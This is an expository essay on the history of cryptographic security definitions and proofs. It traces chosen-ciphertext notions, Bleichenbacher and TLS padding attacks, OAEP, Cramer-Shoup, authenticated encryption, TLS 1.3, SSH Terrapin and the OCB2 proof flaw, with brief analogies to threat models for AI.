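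In the bottom row, IND-CCA2 also implies NM-CCA2. If an adversary could turn the target into a ciphertext of a related message, it could submit that ciphertext to the oracle and use the answer to learn something about the target, as the attacker did with 73 and 41. The two notions are therefore equivalent, and each implies the other four.

No other implications hold. Bellare and colleagues prove this by constructing schemes that meet one notion and fail another. For example, take any scheme that resists lunchtime attacks and have the sender encrypt both the message and its complement, which is the same string with every bit flipped. The message 1010 becomes an encryption of 1010 followed by an encryption of 0101, and the receiver decrypts only the first half. The new scheme still resists lunchtime attacks, but anyone can swap the halves to get an encryption of the complement. So a scheme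 can hide a message from an attacker who had early access to decryption without stopping that attacker, or even one with no access, from tampering with it. The proof only needs such a scheme to exist, even if nobody would build it on purpose.

### The same method for signatures

In their 1984 work on digital signatures, Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest had already separated the attacker's access from the attacker's goals. A signature is a number that the owner of a secret key computes from a message and that anyone can check with the public key. In textbook RSA, the signer raises the message to the secret exponent d. The checker raises the signature to the public exponent e and compares the result with the message.

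Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest ranked what a forger might have to work with. He may have only the public key, or signatures on messages he didn't choose, or signatures on a list of messages he fixed in advance. In the strongest attack, he chooses each message after seeing the signatures on the earlier ones. They separately ranked what he might achieve. At worst, he finds the secret key. Short of that, he may find another way to sign everything, or forge a signature on one message he picked beforehand. The weakest forgery is a valid signature on some message the owner never signed, even gibberish. Their definition requires that even the strongest attack not produce this weakest forgery. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, report that this is still the standard definition.

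Textbook RSA fails it. With the toy key n = 33 and e = 3, anyone can pick 2 as a signature and cube it to get 8, so 2 is a valid signature on 8. The forger can't choose the message this way, but he can if the owner will sign other messages for him. Suppose he wants a signature on 18, which is 8 × 27 mod 33. He asks the owner to sign 8 and 27, receives 2 and 3, and multiplies them to get 6. This is a valid signature on 18 because 6³ = 216, which leaves remainder 18 when divided by 33.

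Some people thought it was impossible to prove that a scheme met the strict requirement. If a proof gives a way to factor n using a forger, an attacker might be able to factor n by using the honest signer instead, as with Rabin's scheme. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest called their solution "paradoxical" because it avoids this problem. Under their assumption, forging is provably hard even for an attacker who can ask for signatures.

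### A million questions to a web server

For most of the 1990s, engineers paid little attention to chosen-ciphertext attacks because they assumed an attacker would need complete decryptions, which few real systems would provide. *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (Bleichenbacher, 1998) showed that an attacker needs only one bit of information per ciphertext, and that web servers were revealing it.

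PKCS #1 was the usual standard for encrypting with RSA. Before encrypting a message, the sender built a block containing, in order, the bytes 0 and 2, at least eight random nonzero bytes, another 0, and the message. Because of the random bytes, encrypting the same message twice gave different ciphertexts. SSL, the protocol for secure web connections that later became TLS, used this format when a browser sent the server a secret from which both would derive their keys. If the decrypted block had the wrong format, the server sent back an error message.

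That error message is a decryption oracle, though a very weak one. As with textbook RSA, an attacker who intercepts the encryption of m can multiply it by the encryption of any number s and get an encryption of m × s mod n. If the server accepts the product, the attacker learns that m × s mod n begins with the bytes 0 and 2, which places it in a narrow range.

A toy version with decimal numbers shows how the attacker narrows down the message. Let n be 1007, and let a correct block be any number from 200 to 299. The attacker has the encryption of a correct block m, which happens to be 237. He tries the multipliers 2, 3, 4 and so on, and the server rejects every one until 14, because 14 × 237 = 3318 leaves remainder 297. He now knows that 14m is between 200 and 299 more than a multiple of 1007. Since m is between 200 and 299, the only multiple that fits is 3021, so m must be between 231 and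 237. The server next accepts 18, which leaves only 235, 236 and 237 of the original hundred candidates, though the attacker has seen nothing decrypted.

With real keys, only about one number in 65,536 begins with the right two bytes, and the other rules of the format exclude some of those. Bleichenbacher estimated that the attack would take about a million ciphertexts for a 1,024-bit key. In his tests, against an oracle he wrote, it took between 300,000 and two million. The same procedure lets an attacker sign messages with the server's key. Hal Finney checked three SSL servers for him and found that two leaked the information used in the attack. One of them checked several features of the block but sent a different error message depending on which check had failed.

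The scheme had no proof of security against such attacks, and Bellare and colleagues pointed out that it failed even the lunchtime definition. The adaptive definition was seven years old by then. A scheme that meets it is safe even if the server gives the attacker the decryption of every ciphertext except the target, so learning only whether the server accepts or rejects those ciphertexts cannot help. Yet *New Attacks on PKCS#1 v1.5 Encryption*, published in 2000, said that active adversaries were generally viewed as "theoretical issues".

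### Twenty-eight years of patches

The designers of TLS kept the format so that old and new software could still communicate, and told servers to hide the error. A server that finds a badly formatted block must continue with a random secret, so that the connection fails later and in the same way whatever was wrong.

This is easy to get wrong. In 2003 Klíma, Pokorný and Rosa found that servers could still leak information through their handling of a version number inside the block. Generating the random secret only when the format was wrong also took time that an attacker might measure. Each new version of TLS had longer instructions than the last. Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2018), in *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, scanned the million most popular websites and found that about 2.8% were vulnerable, including 27 of the top 100. Some servers leaked information by dropping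 the connection, others by waiting, and others by sending the same error message twice. The researchers demonstrated the attack by signing a message with Facebook's private key. Facebook fixed the fault within a week, but the researchers could still distinguish the errors if they left out the last messages of the exchange, so Facebook had to fix it again.

Böck and colleagues thought the overall share was low because OpenSSL, the most widely used TLS library, had implemented the countermeasure properly. But Ronen, Gillham and colleagues, in *The 9 Lives of Bleichenbacher's CAT*, found most of the implementations they studied vulnerable to new variants. Kario (2023), in *Everlasting ROBOT*, then found that OpenSSL's response times differed by just under 30 nanoseconds depending on the decrypted number. Using timing alone, he decrypted a message through another library, M2Crypto, in about nine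 hours on an ordinary laptop. In a blog post quoted in Computer Weekly's *RSA and other crypto systems vulnerable to side-channel attack*, he wrote of "25 years of people trying to patch this fundamentally broken padding mode".

In July 2026 the body that sets internet standards prohibited this use of RSA in TLS 1.2, the last version that still allowed it. Aviram (2026) explains in *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2 and DTLS 1.2* that variants of the attack turn up every few years because the countermeasure is hard to implement correctly. Some old software stays in use after a standard changes, and García Escartín (2026) reported that November in *A Bleichenbacher bit-by-bit oracle attack from partial message knowledge* that exploitable servers and programs still appear periodically.

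So the cycle of attack and patch continued for decades after cryptographers had a definition that would have ended it. The designers were protecting a format that could not meet the definition, and therefore had to find every way a server might reveal one bit.

### OAEP and the gap in its proof

Bleichenbacher recommended replacing the old format with Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP), which Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had published in 1994. OAEP is nearly as fast, and the new version of PKCS #1 adopted it in 1998.

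OAEP uses two public hash functions, G and H, which turn any input into a random-looking string of bits. The sender adds a row of zeros to the message m, picks a random string r, and computes

s = (m followed by zeros) ⊕ G(r)

t = r ⊕ H(s)

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ. She then encrypts s and t together with RSA. The receiver decrypts to get s and t, works out r from t ⊕ H(s), and uses G(r) to uncover the message. If the zeros aren't there, he rejects the ciphertext.

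Someone who makes up a ciphertext without following these steps will almost never produce the zeros. Bellare and Rogaway concluded that anyone who creates a valid ciphertext must already know its message, a property they called plaintext awareness. A decryption oracle would then be useless to an adversary, who would already know any message it returned. Their proof treats G and H as random oracles, meaning that each new input gets a random output, which everyone, including the adversary, can learn only by querying the oracle. The reduction can therefore recover the message from the adversary's queries. Bellare and Rogaway claimed that this made OAEP secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks when used with any function, such as RSA, that is easy to compute but hard to invert without a secret key.

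The argument overlooked the target ciphertext. The adversary did not create it, but might be able to alter it into another valid ciphertext without knowing the message in either. In 1998 Bellare and colleagues corrected the definition of plaintext awareness by giving the adversary ciphertexts made by others. They still listed OAEP among the schemes that satisfied the definition, and nobody noticed for three years that the 1994 proof did not show that it did.

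Victor Shoup found the gap in 2001. He imagined using OAEP with a function that leaves s readable and hides t, but lets anyone flip chosen bits of the hidden t. Such a function is still hard to invert, because nobody can recover t. The adversary flips some message bits in s to get s′, computes H(s) and H(s′), and flips the bits of t wherever those two differ. The receiver then recovers the same r as before, finds the zeros in place, and accepts. The oracle returns the original message with the chosen bits flipped, and the adversary flips them back. No such function was known, but Shoup used the idea to show that a standard proof, which treats the function as a black box, cannot establish OAEP's chosen-ciphertext security by assuming only that the function is hard to invert.

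Later in 2001, Fujisaki, Okamoto, Pointcheval and Stern proved that OAEP is secure with RSA, still treating G and H as random oracles. The adversary needs s to alter the ciphertext this way, and with RSA, unlike with Shoup's function, finding s is about as hard as decrypting the whole ciphertext. Given an algorithm that finds s, one could run it on the ciphertext and again on the ciphertext multiplied by the encryption of a known random number, and the two answers together would determine the rest. But the algorithm has to succeed twice, so an adversary that wins one time in a thousand gives a method of breaking RSA that works only about one time in a million. The theorem therefore guarantees less security for a given key size than the original one claimed.

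In the same year, James Manger showed that careless implementations of OAEP could reveal whether the decrypted number began with a zero byte. Kario notes that an attacker could then decrypt a message with roughly as many queries as the key has bits, which is about a thousand for a 1,024-bit key. The proof doesn't rule this out, because the oracle in the game gives the same answer to every invalid ciphertext.

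### Cramer and Shoup's scheme

Ronald Cramer and Shoup had published a different solution in 1998. It was the first practical scheme whose proof of security against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks did not need random oracles.

It uses two public numbers, g₁ and g₂, and does all its arithmetic modulo a large prime. The receiver picks five secret exponents, x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ and z, and publishes

c = g₁^x₁ · g₂^x₂, d = g₁^y₁ · g₂^y₂, h = g₁^z

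To encrypt m, the sender picks a random r and computes u₁ = g₁^r, u₂ = g₂^r and w = m · h^r. She hashes these three numbers to get a number a, and adds a tag, v = c^r · d^(ra). Before decrypting, the receiver uses his secret exponents to check that

v = u₁^(x₁ + a·y₁) · u₂^(x₂ + a·y₂)

If the tag is wrong, he rejects the ciphertext. Otherwise he divides w by u₁^z, which equals h^r, and recovers m.

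An honest sender uses the same exponent r for u₁ and u₂. If an attacker uses different exponents, the correct tag depends on the individual values of the secret exponents. The public numbers c and d fix only certain combinations of those values, so he can do little better than guess the tag. If he uses the same exponent, the public key already determines the message, so decrypting it reveals nothing new about the secret key. He also can't keep the target's tag and change the rest, because any change gives a different a. The proof relies on the well-studied assumption that, given g^x and g^y, no efficient algorithm can distinguish g^(xy) from a random power of g. It also relies on a mild assumption about the hash function.

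### What the strongest notion left out

Theorists defined adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks in 1991, before they had seen one break a web server. They asked what an adversary might obtain besides the ciphertext and added it to the existing security game. This is good evidence that formal work can get ahead of attackers. Anyone who hopes for a single formal theory of AI goals can also cite the fact that one of the six notions implies all the others. But the definition protected nobody until someone had built a fast scheme that met it and other people had agreed to use that scheme.

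The history is also a reason to be cautious about any definition that looks complete. Semantic security and its two equivalent formulations did not cover chosen-ciphertext attackers. The 1998 map has a similar limit, because it compares only the goals and kinds of access that somebody had thought to include. Cryptographers extended the definition one capability at a time, so the result resembles a set of separate threat models in a common format more than a general theory of adversaries.

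Koblitz and Menezes recount that in 2009 Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz found discrepancies in how people had been stating the adaptive game. Researchers had written the ban on decrypting the target in different ways, and the resulting definitions were not all equivalent.

The 1984 definition of signatures had a larger omission. It requires that nobody be able to forge Alice's signature, but it doesn't prevent Bob from claiming her signature as his own. Suppose Alice signs the lottery number 18 with the toy RSA key from before, and her signature is 6. When 18 wins, Bob publishes his own key, with n = 253 and e = 63. Since 6⁶³ also leaves remainder 18 when divided by 253, Alice's signature is valid under his key too, and he can try to collect the prize. He hasn't forged anything, because Alice did sign that number. Koblitz and Menezes explain that in 1984 people thought of digital signatures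 as replacements for handwritten ones, which nobody would have had a motive to claim as their own. In 2015 a flaw of this kind turned up in a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. An attacker could have obtained a valid certificate for any website, but the developers corrected the protocol before using it.

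## Authenticated encryption and TLS: how definitions reached practice

Public-key encryption is slow, so a browser and a web server use public-key methods only to agree on a shared secret key. They then protect the traffic with faster secret-key encryption. Anyone who controls part of the network can alter that traffic as well as read it. The two sides therefore need privacy, so that nobody else learns what a message says, and authenticity, so that the receiver can tell whether it arrived as the sender wrote it. By the late 1990s cryptographers had defined each property, but they didn't define the combination, called authenticated encryption, until about 2000, although protocols all over the internet already depended on it.

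Even perfect encryption doesn't provide authenticity. In a stream cipher, the sender stretches the key into a long random-looking string, the pad, and transmits message ⊕ pad. If the pad were truly random and the sender never reused it, this would have Shannon's perfect secrecy. Even then, flipping a bit of the ciphertext would flip the same bit of the message. In the usual encoding of text, the digits 1 and 9 differ in a single bit, so someone who knows where the amount appears in a payment order can change $100 to $900 without the key.

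The usual remedy is a message authentication code, or MAC, which computes a short tag from the message and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the tag and checks that it matches the one sent. A MAC is secure if an adversary who can get tags on messages of its choice still can't produce a valid tag for a new message. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest had earlier defined security for digital signatures in the same way.

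### A game for each property

Rogaway defines authenticated encryption by two contests. In both, each encryption takes a nonce, a value such as a counter that the sender never uses twice with the same key.

In the privacy contest, the adversary submits messages with nonces. It gets back either their real encryptions or random strings of the same length, and has to say which:

Advantage = Pr[it answers "real" when they are real] − Pr[it answers "real" when they are random]

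In the authenticity contest, the attacker always gets real encryptions and must produce a new ciphertext that the receiver would accept. Its score is the probability that it succeeds. A good stream cipher does well in the privacy contest but as badly as possible in the authenticity contest, because the receiver accepts any ciphertext.

A scheme that is secure in both contests also resists chosen-ciphertext attacks. If the adversary can't make a valid ciphertext of its own, a decryption oracle will reject everything it submits except ciphertexts it got from the sender, and it either already knows what those contain or isn't allowed to submit them. In *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, Rogaway (2016) merges the contests into one game. The adversary is given either the real encryption and decryption algorithms or a pair of fakes, and has to tell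 which pair it has. The fake encryption algorithm returns random bits, and the fake decryption algorithm rejects every ciphertext. This version also covers data that the sender authenticates but leaves readable, such as the address on a packet.

### Why the definition came so late

The ingredients had been around for years. Rogaway's main explanation for the delay is that "nobody noticed there was anything that needed to be defined". Anyone who wanted both privacy and authenticity used a tool for each. It didn't occur to people that they still had to prove the combination worked, or that they needed a definition to say what "worked" meant.

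Rogaway had overlooked authenticity too. In 1997 he, Bellare and two colleagues adapted Goldwasser and Micali's definition to secret-key encryption, but their version covered only privacy. He recalls that if someone had shown him an encryption scheme that also guaranteed authenticity, he might have advised them not to call it encryption. Meanwhile, people who used encryption often assumed that it detected tampering, as did the designers of Kerberos, a login system from MIT.

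### Three ways to combine encryption and a tag

Three major protocols, SSL, IPsec and SSH, had each combined the tools differently. IPsec protects network traffic in general, and SSH protects remote logins.

| Order | Protocol | What the sender transmits |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate, then encrypt | SSL | An encryption of the message together with its tag |
| Encrypt, then authenticate | IPsec | The ciphertext and a tag on the ciphertext |
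| Encrypt and authenticate | SSH | The ciphertext and a tag on the message |

*Authenticated Encryption* (Bellare and Namprempre, 2000) and *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications* (Krawczyk, 2001) showed that only encrypt-then-authenticate is generically safe, meaning safe with any secure encryption scheme and any secure MAC.

To show how SSL's order can fail, Krawczyk invented a cipher with perfect secrecy. Before applying a random pad, the sender writes each 0 of the message as 00 and each 1 as either 01 or 10, chosen at random. The receiver rejects any message containing the pair 11. Suppose an attacker flips both bits of one pair in the ciphertext. If the message bit was 1, then 01 becomes 10 or the reverse, which still stands for 1, so the message and its tag are unchanged and the receiver accepts. If the bit was 0, then 00 becomes 11 and the receiver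 rejects. The attacker learns the bit by seeing whether the receiver accepts, and over enough transmissions he can learn a whole password. The tag was meant to protect authenticity and doesn't prevent this loss of privacy. In IPsec's order the tag covers the ciphertext, so the receiver rejects every altered ciphertext, whatever the bit was.

A cipher and a MAC can each meet their own security definitions and still reveal the message when combined. Separate threat models for AI failures could have the same problem, so they also need at least one definition for the whole system that has to satisfy them.

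Krawczyk also proved that SSL's order was safe with the two kinds of encryption SSL used, stream ciphers and cipher block chaining (CBC). CBC builds on a block cipher such as AES, which scrambles 16 bytes at a time. The sender combines each block of the message with the previous ciphertext block, using ⊕, before scrambling it. She combines the first block with a starting value instead. Krawczyk concluded that the implementations of SSL at the time were safe, but cautioned that a seemingly harmless change to the encryption could make them insecure.

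"Encrypt, then authenticate" became a rule of thumb, but following it didn't guarantee security. The international standard ISO 19772 cited Bellare and Namprempre in support of a scheme that encrypted first, but it didn't require CBC's starting value to be random and left that value out of the tag. An attacker who flips bits of the starting value flips the same bits in the first block of the message, and the tag still matches. In *Reconsidering Generic Composition*, Namprempre, Rogaway and Shrimpton blame people's habit of quoting the theorem without the type of encryption it is about. They started from the type that standards describe and examined 160 ways of adding a MAC. Eight are always secure with good bounds, and 148 are meaningless or wrong.

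### Breaking the NSA's mode

Once there was a definition, designers could look for schemes that met it with less computation. Charanjit Jutla soon found one that provided both properties with little more computation than encryption alone. In 2001 the US National Security Agency (NSA) submitted its own scheme, Dual Counter Mode, to NIST, the government's standards institute. Barreto (2001) reported in *NSA's new mode of operation broken in less than 24 hours* that the mode had taken 18 months to develop.

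Rogaway read the description, broke the mode in less than a day and told NIST privately. Pompiliu Donescu, Virgil Gligor and David Wagner broke it independently. Wagner (2001) reported in a post that neither variant provided secrecy or integrity against chosen-plaintext attacks, and that they did not look worth repairing.

Rogaway's explanation is that these people knew the definition and the NSA's designers did not. He writes that the flaw was "pretty obvious" to someone who understood the definition. An attacker who knows the rules of the game can search for allowed moves that win, without having to prove anything. Rogaway adds that whoever first defines a complicated goal usually goes on to break all the existing protocols for it without much effort.

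He is not a neutral witness, and both he and Gligor had designed rival modes, so they knew from experience where such schemes fail. Still, the NSA also had experience, and at least two groups found fatal flaws in its design within days.

### Numbers in place of "negligible"

Block ciphers had been a problem for the theory because its asymptotic definitions require an adversary's advantage to become negligible as the key size n grows. DES, the standard block cipher of the early 1990s, has a fixed 56-bit key and fixed 64-bit blocks. An attacker can try all 2⁵⁶ keys in a fixed amount of time, which counts as efficient under these definitions. By that standard, no block cipher is secure, and neither is anything built from one.

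Bellare and Rogaway ran into this at IBM, where they had gone from MIT hoping to bring theory to practitioners. Rogaway writes that their colleagues wore "two hats", writing theory papers in one and designing real systems by intuition in the other. Theorists could already build a MAC from any function that is easy to compute and hard to invert, but the result was extremely slow. Engineers used CBC-MAC, which runs CBC over the message and keeps only the last block as the tag. It was fast and widely standardized, but nobody had proved anything about it.

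Bellare and Rogaway's solution, concrete security, is to stop defining when a scheme "is secure". Each adversary simply has an advantage, which is a number, and a theorem gives an explicit limit on it. In 1994, with Joe Kilian, they proved such a limit for CBC-MAC when all messages have the same length. If an adversary sees tags on q messages of m blocks each, and a block has n bits, then

Pr[forgery] ≤ (advantage against the block cipher) + 2m²q²/2ⁿ

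where the advantage is that of an attack on the block cipher taking about as long as the forger does. Take AES, with n = 128, and a billion messages of one kilobyte. Each message is 64 blocks, and the last term comes to about 2⁻⁵⁵, or one in 36 quadrillion. With DES a kilobyte is 128 blocks, and for a billion messages the term is far above 1, so the theorem promises nothing. To keep it below one in a million, a DES user would have to change keys after about 23,000 messages. An engineer can act on that, whereas "negligible for large n" is no help in deciding when to change a key.

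Asymptotic and concrete security are closer than they look, since anyone with a little experience can extract a concrete bound from an asymptotic proof. Rogaway thinks the choice between them mattered more for its effect on the field. In his view, asymptotic language put practitioners off and encouraged theorists to ignore efficiency, until the two groups went to separate conferences and neither thought the other had much to say. Asymptotic statements also hide losses in a reduction, such as the one in the proof for OAEP with RSA, which matter to anyone choosing a key size.

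### Padding attacks on TLS

In 2001, Krawczyk judged SSL's use of CBC safe. The following year, Serge Vaudenay found an attack on it. Krawczyk's analysis had left out a small step. CBC needs a whole number of blocks, so TLS adds padding after computing the tag and before encrypting, which leaves the padding uncovered by the tag. The padding is one byte of value 0, two bytes of value 1, three bytes of value 2, and so on.

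Suppose an attacker wants the last byte of an encrypted block. He sends the server a message that ends with a block of his own, whose last byte is g, followed by the target block. To decrypt the target block, the server unscrambles it, which gives a last byte d, and computes d ⊕ g. A result of 0 looks like correct padding, so the attacker tries values of g, at most 256, until the server accepts the padding. He then knows that d is almost certainly g, and he computes d ⊕ the last byte of the original preceding block to get the byte he wanted.

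The server rejects all these messages because the tag is wrong. But OpenSSL skipped the tag check when the padding was bad, so it answered sooner. In 2003 Vaudenay and three colleagues used this timing difference to recover a password. Each failure ended the connection, so they relied on software that logs in repeatedly with the same password.

The designers patched TLS in version 1.1 in 2006. The patch required servers to check a message's tag even when the padding was bad, as if there were no padding. The designers admitted that this left a small timing difference, because computing a tag takes longer for some message lengths than for others, but they believed nobody could exploit it. AlFardan and Paterson exploited it in *Lucky Thirteen* in 2013. Their basic attack needed about eight million connections to recover one block. They estimated that an attacker with a malicious script running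 in the victim's browser would need about 8,000 connections per byte of a login cookie. Every implementation they examined was vulnerable to this attack, a variant of it, or an older attack. The fix in OpenSSL took about 500 lines of code.

Paterson and two colleagues had already published a security proof for this construction, including its padding, in 2011. The proof assumed that the server never reveals why it rejected a message, and AlFardan and Paterson point out that real servers broke this assumption. If TLS had encrypted first and then authenticated the ciphertext, a server could have discarded the altered messages without looking at the padding.

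Other weaknesses in TLS waited as long for a fix:

| Weakness | Publicly known | Working attack on TLS |
|---|---|---|
| Each message's CBC starting value is predictable | 1995 | 2011 |
| The RC4 stream cipher's pad is not quite random | 2001 | 2013 |
| Compressing before encrypting reveals content through length | 2002 | 2012 |
| Checking bad padding takes a different time | 2006 | 2013 |

Several patches weakened security elsewhere. After the 2011 attack, many sites switched from CBC to RC4. Researchers then found better attacks on RC4, and the standards body banned it in 2015. The group in charge of TLS seemed to replace weak designs only after someone showed a working attack. Researchers had little reason to step in earlier, since they built their reputations by breaking protocols already in use.

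### Testing TLS 1.3 before release

Older versions of TLS were released, then broken and patched. TLS 1.3, which the working group began in 2014 and published in 2018, was broken and fixed before its release. The group issued more than twenty drafts, invited researchers to attack them, and in February 2016 brought researchers and engineers together at a workshop on whether the protocol was ready.

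Definitions directly shaped at least one part of TLS 1.3's design. Under the standard definition, a protocol for agreeing on keys is secure if an adversary can't tell the agreed key from a random one. TLS 1.2 could not meet this definition because it used the new key to encrypt the last messages of the negotiation, so an adversary could test a candidate key by checking whether it decrypted those messages properly. Researchers had to invent a special definition to prove anything about it. TLS 1.3 uses separate keys for the negotiation and for the traffic that follows, which made proofs easier. From the seventh draft on, the negotiation also drew heavily on OPTLS, a protocol that Krawczyk and Hoeteck Wee had designed alongside a proof of its security.

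Cremers, Horvat and colleagues modelled the tenth draft in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol or proves there are none within the model. The draft met its goals. They then added a feature the group was planning, which lets a user prove her identity after the connection has started, and found that an attacker could impersonate her. The next draft included the feature with a fix. Another team had proved by hand that the tenth draft was secure but missed this attack, presumably because the feature was not yet officially part of the protocol.

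The goals were unfinished for much of this time. In the tenth draft, the security appendix had a note that the entire analysis needed to be rewritten. By draft 21, the appendix listed eight properties, including that an attacker can't make the two sides use an older version of the protocol. The group chose not to prevent an attacker from recording the data in a returning user's first message and sending it again. The standard warns about this and leaves applications to deal with it.

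### Definitions, deletions and scrutiny

TLS 1.3 dropped CBC, RC4, compression and the old RSA key exchange that Bleichenbacher had attacked. Those deletions alone rule out every attack in the table above, and deleting a feature does not require a proof. In *TLS 1.2 Update for Long-term Support*, Gutmann (2019) proposed keeping the old version and fixing its flaws, for equipment that may go a decade between updates. If that is feasible, much of the gain in security did not require a new protocol.

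TLS now allows only authenticated encryption, and Rogaway expected in 2016 that this would end the long run of attacks on how TLS protects its traffic. Without the definition, designers would have had no reliable way to tell a sound replacement from an unsound one like the NSA's mode. But TLS 1.2 had offered authenticated encryption since 2008, and in January 2013 only about 11% of surveyed websites supported that version. Authenticated encryption displaced the weaker options only after attacks had discredited them and TLS 1.3 had left them out.

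The effect of definitions is harder to separate from the effect of scrutiny. Researchers had published proofs about older versions too, but usually about part of the protocol, and after millions of people were using it. TLS 1.3 differed partly because researchers analyzed it before deployment, and partly because their tools had matured. The flaw that Cremers and colleagues found is the best evidence for definitions, since their program could search for a violation only because they had stated precisely what a violation was. But careful reviewers might have found it without a formal model, and there is no version of TLS 1.3 designed without definitions to compare. A fair estimate is that deleting old features closed most of the known flaws, while definitions determined what replaced those features and caught some new flaws before anyone could exploit them.

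## What a security proof leaves uncovered

An engineer can rely on a security proof for a working system only if six conditions hold, and each has failed at least once. The security game has to allow everything a real attacker can do, and the proof must contain no mistakes. If the proof assumes an idealized part, such as a perfectly random hash function, the real part has to be as good. The computer must not leak secrets by some other route, the theorem's numerical bounds have to be strong enough to be useful, and the computational problem the proof relies on has to be hard.

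### Packets that the SSH proofs left out

SSH encrypts each packet and adds a tag computed on the unencrypted contents, which is not safe in general. In 2002 Bellare, Namprempre and Tadayoshi Kohno examined whether it was safe in SSH. They found that SSH took the starting value for CBC encryption from the end of the previous packet, so an attacker knew it before choosing a message. Wei Dai had pointed out the same weakness. The three researchers proposed small changes, such as a random starting value for each packet, and proved that the changed versions provided privacy and authenticity. Tagging the unencrypted contents did no harm because the tag also covered a packet counter, so identical messages got different tags.

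In 2009 Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson found a way to recover plaintext from SSH that also worked on one of the versions proved secure in 2002. Each packet begins with its length, in four encrypted bytes. The receiver has to decrypt these first, because it can't check the tag until it knows where the packet ends. An attacker takes a ciphertext block he wants to read and sends it as the start of a new packet. The receiver decrypts it, treats the first four bytes as a length, and waits for that much data. The attacker sends data a little at a time until the receiver reports a bad tag. The amount he has sent reveals the four decrypted bytes, and combining them with ciphertext he has seen gives him the first four bytes of the original plaintext block.

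OpenSSH, the most common implementation, limited the damage by rejecting any length above 2¹⁸ bytes. A random 32-bit number passed this check only if its first 14 bits were all 0. OpenSSH then rejected any length that didn't fit a whole number of 16-byte blocks, which eliminated 15 out of 16 of the rest. The attack therefore recovered 14 bits with probability 2⁻¹⁴ and 32 bits with probability 2⁻¹⁸, about one in 262,000, and each attempt ended the connection.

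The 2002 proof was correct, but its game left out partly delivered packets. The game's decryption oracle receives a complete ciphertext and immediately returns a message or a rejection, so the proof does not cover an attacker who sends part of a packet and learns from how long the receiver keeps waiting. Paterson and Watson later wrote a definition in which the adversary delivers ciphertext in pieces, and proved that SSH meets it when it uses a block cipher to generate a pad instead of CBC.

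In 2023, Fabian Bäumer, Marcus Brinkmann and Jörg Schwenk found another gap, which they exploited in an attack they named Terrapin. Both ends of an SSH connection count packets from the moment they connect, before encryption starts. They use this count to check tags but never send it. An attacker who controls the network can insert a meaningless packet into the unencrypted opening, which puts the client's count one ahead, and then delete the server's first encrypted packet. The next packet has the number the client expects, so its tag is valid and neither side detects the loss. The deleted packet can be the one that announces optional features, including a defence that disguises the timing of a user's keystrokes. The researchers scanned the internet and found that about 77% of SSH servers supported a vulnerable mode.

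Proofs about SSH's encryption assumed that both sides start with the same keys and the same packet count. The Terrapin attack makes the counts differ before encryption starts. It works against modes that OpenSSH added about a decade after the 2002 proof, even though these encrypt first and then authenticate, as theory recommends. SSH's original order happens to resist the attack, because deleting a packet garbles the next one and its tag then fails. The fix resets the count when encryption starts.

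### A mistake in the proof of OCB2

Rogaway published OCB2, a fast mode of authenticated encryption, in 2004 with a security proof. In 2009 it became part of ISO 19772, which also contained a faulty encrypt-then-authenticate scheme. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that an attacker who sees one suitable encryption can always forge a message.

The attack is short enough to give in full. Write E for the block cipher. The sender applies it to the nonce to get a secret block L, and derives further secret blocks 2L, 4L and 6L by a kind of doubling in which 6L = 4L ⊕ 2L. Let ℓ be the number 128, the length of a full block, written as a block. If a message has ℓ as its first block and M as its second, the sender transmits a tag and

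C₁ = E(ℓ ⊕ 2L) ⊕ 2L

C₂ = M ⊕ E(ℓ ⊕ 4L)

An attacker who knows M can compute M ⊕ C₂, which is E(ℓ ⊕ 4L). He then submits the single block C₁ ⊕ ℓ with the same nonce. To decrypt a one-block message, the receiver combines it with E(ℓ ⊕ 2L), which here leaves ℓ ⊕ 2L. The correct tag for a one-block message is E(message ⊕ 6L), so here it is

E(ℓ ⊕ 2L ⊕ 6L) = E(ℓ ⊕ 4L)

The attacker already has this value. He sends it as the tag, and the receiver accepts.

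Rogaway's proof treats the block cipher as a separate random scrambler for each secret block. This is justified only if each secret block is always used in the same way. For an ordinary message block, the sender adds the secret block before and after scrambling, but for the last message block, only before. In the forgery, the secret block 2L is added before and after scrambling when the sender encrypts, but only before when the receiver decrypts. The proof used a lemma that assumes this never happens, without checking that an adversary couldn't cause it.

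Within weeks, Bertram Poettering and Tetsu Iwata extended the attack to read encrypted messages, and ISO later withdrew the mode. The mistake had gone unnoticed for 14 years, twice as long as the one in the proof of OAEP. A computer-checked proof would probably have exposed the missing condition, so errors like this should become rarer. But a computer checks only whether a proof establishes the stated theorem, so it would have accepted the SSH proof.

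### Replacing a random oracle with a real hash function

The proofs for OAEP treat its hash functions as random oracles, which give every new input a random answer. Bellare and Rogaway proposed this model in 1993 as a compromise between theory and practice. Designers prove a scheme secure with a random oracle, then replace the oracle with an ordinary hash function and hope the scheme stays secure. But a hash function is a short public program, and anyone can write another program that contains it.

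In 1998 Ran Canetti, Goldreich and Shai Halevi proved that a scheme can be provably secure with a random oracle and yet insecure with every real hash function. A simplified version of their example adds a contrived rule to a secure signature scheme. Before signing a message, the signer treats it as a program, runs it with its own text as input, and compares the output with the hash of that text. If the two match, the signer reveals the secret key. With a random oracle the rule is harmless, because nobody can find a program that predicts the oracle's answer. With a real hash function, an attacker can ask for a signature on the hash function's code. The output then matches the hash, and the signer reveals the key.

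Nobody would build that scheme, so many cryptographers concluded that the model was safe for sensible designs. The three authors couldn't agree on what their result implied and wrote separate conclusions. For more than 25 years, every failure of this kind involved a protocol designed to fail.

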